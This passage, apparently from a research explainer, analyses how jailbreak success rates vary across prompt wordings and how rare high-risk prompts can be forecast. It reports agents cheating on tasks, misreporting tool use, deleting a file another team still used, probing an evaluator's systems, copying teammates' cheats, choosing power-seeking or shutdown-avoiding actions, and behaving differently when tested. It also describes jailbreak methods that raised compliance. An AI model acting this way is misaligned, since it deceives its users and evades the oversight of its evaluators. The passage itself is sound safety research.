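On the main data, the formula did about as well for two other post-trained models, with an R² of 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B. It did worse for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.40, and worst for Gemma-2-9B, at 0.19. Sampling error limits the R² that any such prediction can reach, and that limit was only 0.61 for the base model and 0.44 for Gemma. In every model, the formula had no predictive power at the input layer and did best 80% to 95% of the way through the network. The formula therefore detects something that the model computes and that could not be read directly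 from the altered input.

To test whether this correlation was causal, Biroli slightly adjusted the noise in some prompts to move the predicted rate up or down by about one standard deviation, while keeping the total noise the same. The measured rate rose from 5.6% to 16.4% with the upward adjustment and fell to 2.2% with the downward one. Adjustments of similar or larger size in random directions left it between 5.8% and 5.9%. With the stricter HarmBench judge, the rates were much lower but moved in the same directions.

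Adding to the activations directly had a far weaker effect. An addition as large as the natural variation between noisy versions changed the logarithm of the rate by about a thirtieth of what the correlation would imply. So the direction Biroli found is more useful for identifying dangerous wordings than for explaining why they are dangerous.

In about 1% of the noisy prompts in these tests, the last token's activations grew to more than 20 times their normal size. Granite Guardian, the main judge, flagged 65% of the answers to those prompts, while the HarmBench judge flagged 0.4%, so whether the model counts as having entered a harmful mode depends on the judge. Because most of Granite's flags on this model were false alarms, the R² of 0.69 measures how predictable the flags are, which is not quite the same as how predictable harmful answers are.

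### Base models and post-trained models

Biroli also fitted the formula to a base model, which has had no post-training. For a typical request, e^(−α) is the highest rate any wording can reach. The distribution of η gives the share of wordings whose rate is less than a tenth of that maximum. The table lists both quantities, calculated from the values fitted at temperature 1.

| Model | Highest rate for a typical request | Wordings below a tenth of that rate |
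|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 57% | almost none |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 12% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, post-trained | 16% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 63% | 73% |
| Gemma-2-9B, post-trained | 7% | 0.3% |

The base Qwen model complied about half the time however the noise changed the prompt. Post-training reduced the highest compliance rate by a factor of about five, and the rates for most wordings by far more, so it seems to have suppressed harmful answers unevenly across wordings. This is roughly what we would expect if, as the selection account of many-shot prompting holds, post-training makes harmful behaviour improbable without removing it.

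However, the best-fitting hypothesis differs between models. Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to reachable modes, with high rates on some wordings and very low rates on most. Gemma-2-9B comes closest to an uneven floor, because its highest rate is fairly low and nearly all its wordings have rates within a factor of ten of it. That narrow range may also be why its activations predicted so little about differences between wordings.

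The choice of judge can change the classification. With HarmBench labels, the fitted maximum for a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B drops from 16% to under 1%, while the share of wordings below a tenth of the maximum rises from 39% to 64%. The model's rates are then small everywhere but still vary widely between wordings, which fits none of the three hypotheses exactly.

All of these results come from open models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters. Biroli added random noise to the numbers that represent the words and, as a check, made random changes to the characters, but did not test paraphrases. The noise strength differed between model families, so the table is more reliable for comparing the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which received the same noise, than for comparing families.

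### How wide the modes are

Resampling lets us estimate roughly what share of wordings belong to a mode. If rates outside the mode are negligible, that share is the request's average success rate divided by its success rate on resampling. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, half the requests had succeeded after 250 attempts, so a request in the middle of the set had an average rate of about 0.28%. Dividing by the average resampling rate of 46% gives about one wording in 170. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took 10,000 attempts to reach the same point, the share is about one in 2,000. These estimates assume that the average resampling rate applies to a request in the middle of the set, and the rate may be lower for hard requests.

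The modes for spoken requests seem narrow. Hughes and colleagues applied the same 480 random combinations of audio effects to every request, and no combination succeeded on more than 4% of them with either Gemini model. Small changes to a successful recording also made it less likely to succeed when the model was sampled again. Playing the speech 10% faster before applying the effects cut the success rate by a factor of ten, and adding "please" and "thanks" cut it from 14.6% to 2.5%. Even a new copy that sounded identical but had a slightly different waveform lowered the rate to 9.7%. These results are more consistent with safety training failing in many small regions, different for each request, than in one large region.

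Paraphrases suggest something broader, though less extreme. For about half of the 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the original wording drew no harmful answer in 100 samples, but the worst of 25 paraphrases did. A paraphrase usually needs a harmful-answer rate of around 1% or more to do that. Someone who rephrased such a request a couple of dozen times would probably come across one without looking for it. Random distortions and paraphrases cover different parts of the space of possible prompts, so a width measured with one is weak evidence about the width for the other.

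### Why many-shot success does not decide the matter

If "whatever its wording" covers every possible prompt, many-shot prompting refutes both noise floors. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to about half of the deceptive requests when the context contained 128 examples, so some contexts do make harmful output likely. But this result doesn't show how a model behaves on prompts without examples. A model could give harmful output at a rate of exactly 0.0001 on every ordinary wording of every request and still comply once its context is full of examples of compliance. The successes under repeated sampling would then come from a uniform floor, and those under many-shot prompting from a mode.

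It also does not show that the mode existed before the examples. If the examples teach the model to comply, they create the condition under which harmful output is likely, and a stray prompt could hardly have reached it. If they select a behaviour the model already has, a much shorter cue might reach the same condition. The learning curves are compatible with both accounts.

A many-shot success rate is also an average over requests. Hughes and colleagues report that a fixed set of 100 examples raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.6% (one of 159 requests) to 6.3% (ten). The examples may have given every request about a 6% chance of a harmful answer, or they may have made ten requests almost certain to succeed and left the others unchanged. Sending each of the 159 prompts, with the examples included, a hundred more times would distinguish the two cases.

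## How often ordinary use reaches high-risk prompts

A prompt that draws harmful output half the time does little damage if people rarely send it. Testers chose most of the requests and wordings in the experiments above, so the results give little idea of how often ordinary users get harmful output. That depends on which prompts people send and how the per-attempt rates vary among them.

### One persistent person and a million users

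In one imaginary model, the clustered model, 1 prompt in 100,000 has a per-attempt rate of 0.3 and the rest have a rate of zero. In another, the even model, every prompt has a rate of 0.000003. A randomly chosen prompt therefore has the same 0.000003 chance of getting a harmful answer from either model. If a million users each send a different randomly chosen prompt once, both models give three harmful answers on average and have about a 5% chance of giving none, so counting harmful answers in this traffic cannot distinguish the two models.

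If one person sends a single prompt a million times, the even model gives a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer, whatever the prompt. The clustered model gives a 0.001% chance if the prompt is picked at random. But in that model, someone who already has a high-risk prompt needs only ten attempts for a 97% chance.

A tester can quickly tell the two models apart by resampling the failed prompts. If the tester sends each of three failed prompts 100 more times, the clustered model gives about 90 harmful answers and the even model almost certainly gives none. With so few failures, the tester can also read the original answers to rule out mistakes by the judge.

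The best way to divide a fixed number of test answers among prompts also differs. Suppose a developer samples a million answers from each model, 1,000 for each of 1,000 prompts. The even model has a 95% chance of giving at least one harmful answer. For the clustered model, there is a 99% chance that the test includes no high-risk prompt and so finds no harmful answers. Sampling one answer to each of a million different prompts would give a 95% chance of finding a harmful answer in either model.

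Real attackers try many prompts and also repeat them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives totals for its latest attack competition, held in November 2026. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded, but only 1,179 participants succeeded at least once. If everyone had made the average of about 1,260 attempts, each with a 2.8% chance of success, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. Either many participants made only a few attempts or some were much better at it than others, and the totals don't show which.

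### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment in which users send n queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest per-attempt rate among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose rate exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, this is the share of use that falls in a mode, as defined earlier.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once.

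The two imaginary models have the same aggregate risk but differ on the other measures.

| Measure, for a million queries | Clustered model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.3 | 0.000003 |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold 10%) | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 95% | 95% |

A developer who tests 1,000 queries is unlikely to see a prompt that occurs once in 100,000. Jones and colleagues estimate how often such rare prompts produce harmful output from how that rate increases among the worst of the 1,000.

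### A straight line through the worst prompts

They first convert each query's rate p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A rate of 10^-12 has a score of −3.3, a rate of 0.001 has a score of −1.9, and a rate of 0.5 has a score of 0.37. A higher rate always means a higher score. Any real number is a valid score and converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a line of scores never produces a rate outside that range.

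The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw approaches one of three types as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues assume that for these scores it is the Gumbel distribution, which gives the largest draw this chance of exceeding ψ:

1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

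where μ sets the location and β the spread. When ψ is large, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε for any tiny ε. The chance is therefore close to e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in ψ. The chance that the largest of many scores exceeds a high value is roughly the number of scores times the share S(ψ) of all queries with scores above that value. So the logarithm of this share is also approximately a straight line:

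log S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, set S equal to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Converted back to a rate Q(n), this becomes

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, this is a power law that falls as n grows. It is separate from the power laws for repeated attempts and for examples in the context. Its exponent describes how much worse the worst prompt sent so far becomes as people send more distinct prompts.

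The researchers estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest rate is 10^-6 and the highest is 10^-4. One query in 100 reaches the first rate, and one in 1,000 reaches the second. Between these two points, the negative logarithm of the rate falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries has a rate of about 0.2% and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. The line reaches 10% at about one query in 2.6 million, which is the forecast behaviour frequency for that threshold.

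To estimate the aggregate risk, the researchers simulate a deployment. They assign each simulated query a random rank, then take its rate from the test results for most ranks and from the line for the very highest.

With only ten points, the forecast depends a lot on luck in the sample. If the highest rate in this example were 10^-3 and the line still passed through both points, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 18% instead of 1.7%.

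The choice of a Gumbel distribution rests mainly on an analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, in which the logarithm of the error falls steadily with the logarithm of the effort. Even if the choice is correct, the line may not be straight over the range of the forecast. For example, the largest of many draws from a bell curve approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the bell curve's tail bends slowly downward. In that case, a straight line would overestimate the rates of the worst prompts. Jones and colleagues report a slight tendency to overestimate, which increases the further ahead they forecast.

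### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models on these queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing the answer, or a key word in that sentence. This method can measure extremely small probabilities but leaves out every other harmful answer.

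The table compares the average errors, in powers of ten, with those of a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. (Biroli's log-normal model, by contrast, fits a bell curve to the logarithms of the rates themselves.)

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, all test sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.8 | 4.0 |
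| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

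In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained the key word. The average error in the worst-query forecasts was only 0.17 powers of ten. Counting answers this way comes closer to measuring a real per-attempt rate, although an answer can contain the key word and still be useless.

They also found cases where the aggregate risk was high although no single query had a high rate, so some of the risk in their query sets was spread over many prompts, as it is for the even model.

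Another experiment looked at how often a model makes misaligned choices when its users have no harmful intent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. It also wrote questions that offered two actions, one of which would let the model gain power, avoid a shutdown, or move its weights or important information elsewhere. The rate for each system prompt was the probability that the model picked that action.

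The straight-line method's forecasts of the highest rate were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers would most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test had a rate above 0.5. In that case the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 for the straight-line method and 0.18 for the baseline. The straight-line method was much better than the baseline at forecasting how many system prompts would make the misaligned action the more likely choice, with an average error of 1.05 powers of ten against 4.10. These forecasts concern ordinary instructions, but a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

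Models wrote the queries in both experiments, and the test and deployment sets came from the same pool. The results therefore show that a small sample can forecast a larger one of the same kind, but not that model-written queries resemble what people send, or that the forecast would hold if people used a model differently. The forecasts also covered at most about a thousandfold increase in queries, while forecasting one day of a service that answers a billion queries a day from a test of 1,000 would require a millionfold increase.

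### Predicting the rates of new phrasings

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with rates that count any answer the judge labels harmful. They took their estimates for the Grok-3 paraphrases described earlier, 7,725 in all, and used a random 30% to predict the worst rate among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of phrasings with rates no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new phrasings has a higher rate is

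1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of phrasings produce harmful output more than 10% of the time, 100 new phrasings have a 63% chance of including at least one of these. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones at several thresholds.

This test was easier than forecasting for new requests. The paraphrases, 25 per request, were split at random, so nearly every request had some in both parts, and the method was making predictions for new wordings of requests it had already covered. All the requests also came from a set of harmful ones. Angell and colleagues suggest modelling ordinary users' prompts and estimating rates for them, but leave this to future work because typical safe prompts fail too rarely to check the estimates by direct sampling.

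### Rates in real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured failures in real ChatGPT use. They took random user messages from recent conversations, kept everything before each one, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. An automated judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool. After the release, the researchers applied the same judge to the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses the method alongside targeted tests before releasing a model.

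The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that had caused failures before, predicted it correctly in 7 of 13. Such tests measure how a model behaves on high-risk prompts but not how often users send them, and the rate in real use depends on both. However, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

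The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, or about one in 2,800. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software, not to changes in what users asked. So the tools and settings around a model can greatly change its failure rate even when users ask the same things.

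Calculator hacking probably clusters in conversations that call for a calculation, but that is little evidence of whether a particular conversation would produce it again. Williams and colleagues could test this by having a model answer each failed conversation 100 more times, since their method already keeps the conversation fixed while a model writes a new answer. They report only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons, so they have not published whether these failures come from a few high-risk conversations or from small rates across many. A single answer per conversation is also not enough for Jones and colleagues' method, which requires a rate for each prompt.

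This kind of direct count will probably miss very rare failures. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, which applies importance sampling to prompts instead of answers. Their data also leave out business customers, developers who use the models through their own software, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe ordinary chat better than they describe language model use as a whole.

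### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, can fail without anyone making a harmful request. Gray Swan's tracker includes a test for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times.

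Each model's published cheating rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it sets a minimum for how many of them involved cheating. That minimum is the number of scenarios it would take to produce the average if the agent cheated every time in each one.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Fewest scenarios that could produce this rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 1 |
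| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in most of the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's average could come from a 20% rate in one scenario and none in the others, or from 0.8% in all of them. If every run had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, only about one variant in 1,600 would have cheating in two or more of its five runs, so even a few such variants in the detailed results would be good evidence of clustering. Outsiders can't resample the test items because Gray Swan keeps them private so that they stay out of training data.

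The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined in its cybersecurity tests cheated at least once. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This is only one case, but Williams and colleagues also remark that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. Broken tools and impossible tasks are common in ordinary work, so agents may reach high-risk conditions more often than chatbots do.

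Agents that share their work can also create these conditions for one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On new problems with an empty shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had also been empty.

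This breaks the aggregate-risk formula's assumption that answers are independent. Suppose ten agents work in sequence, each with a 2% chance of cheating on its own. If they cannot see each other's work, the expected number that cheat is 0.2. If the chance rises to 94% once any earlier agent has cheated, the expected number is about 1. The chance that at least one cheats is 18% in both cases, so the extra cheating occurs in occasional large clusters. Resampling a later agent with a shared record that includes cheating would show a very high rate of cheating, although the same agent would seldom cheat with an empty record.

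Test results may also differ from behaviour in real use because a model responds to the test itself. Williams and colleagues had a separate GPT-5.2 model judge whether transcripts came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' agents in safety tests with comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose worsened them. Failure rates from artificial scenarios may therefore overestimate failure rates in real use, at least for tests and models like these.

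Users' own reports can't show how often agents misbehave. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents of misbehaving agents from public posts, including 121 that an automated classifier rated severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and there is no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.
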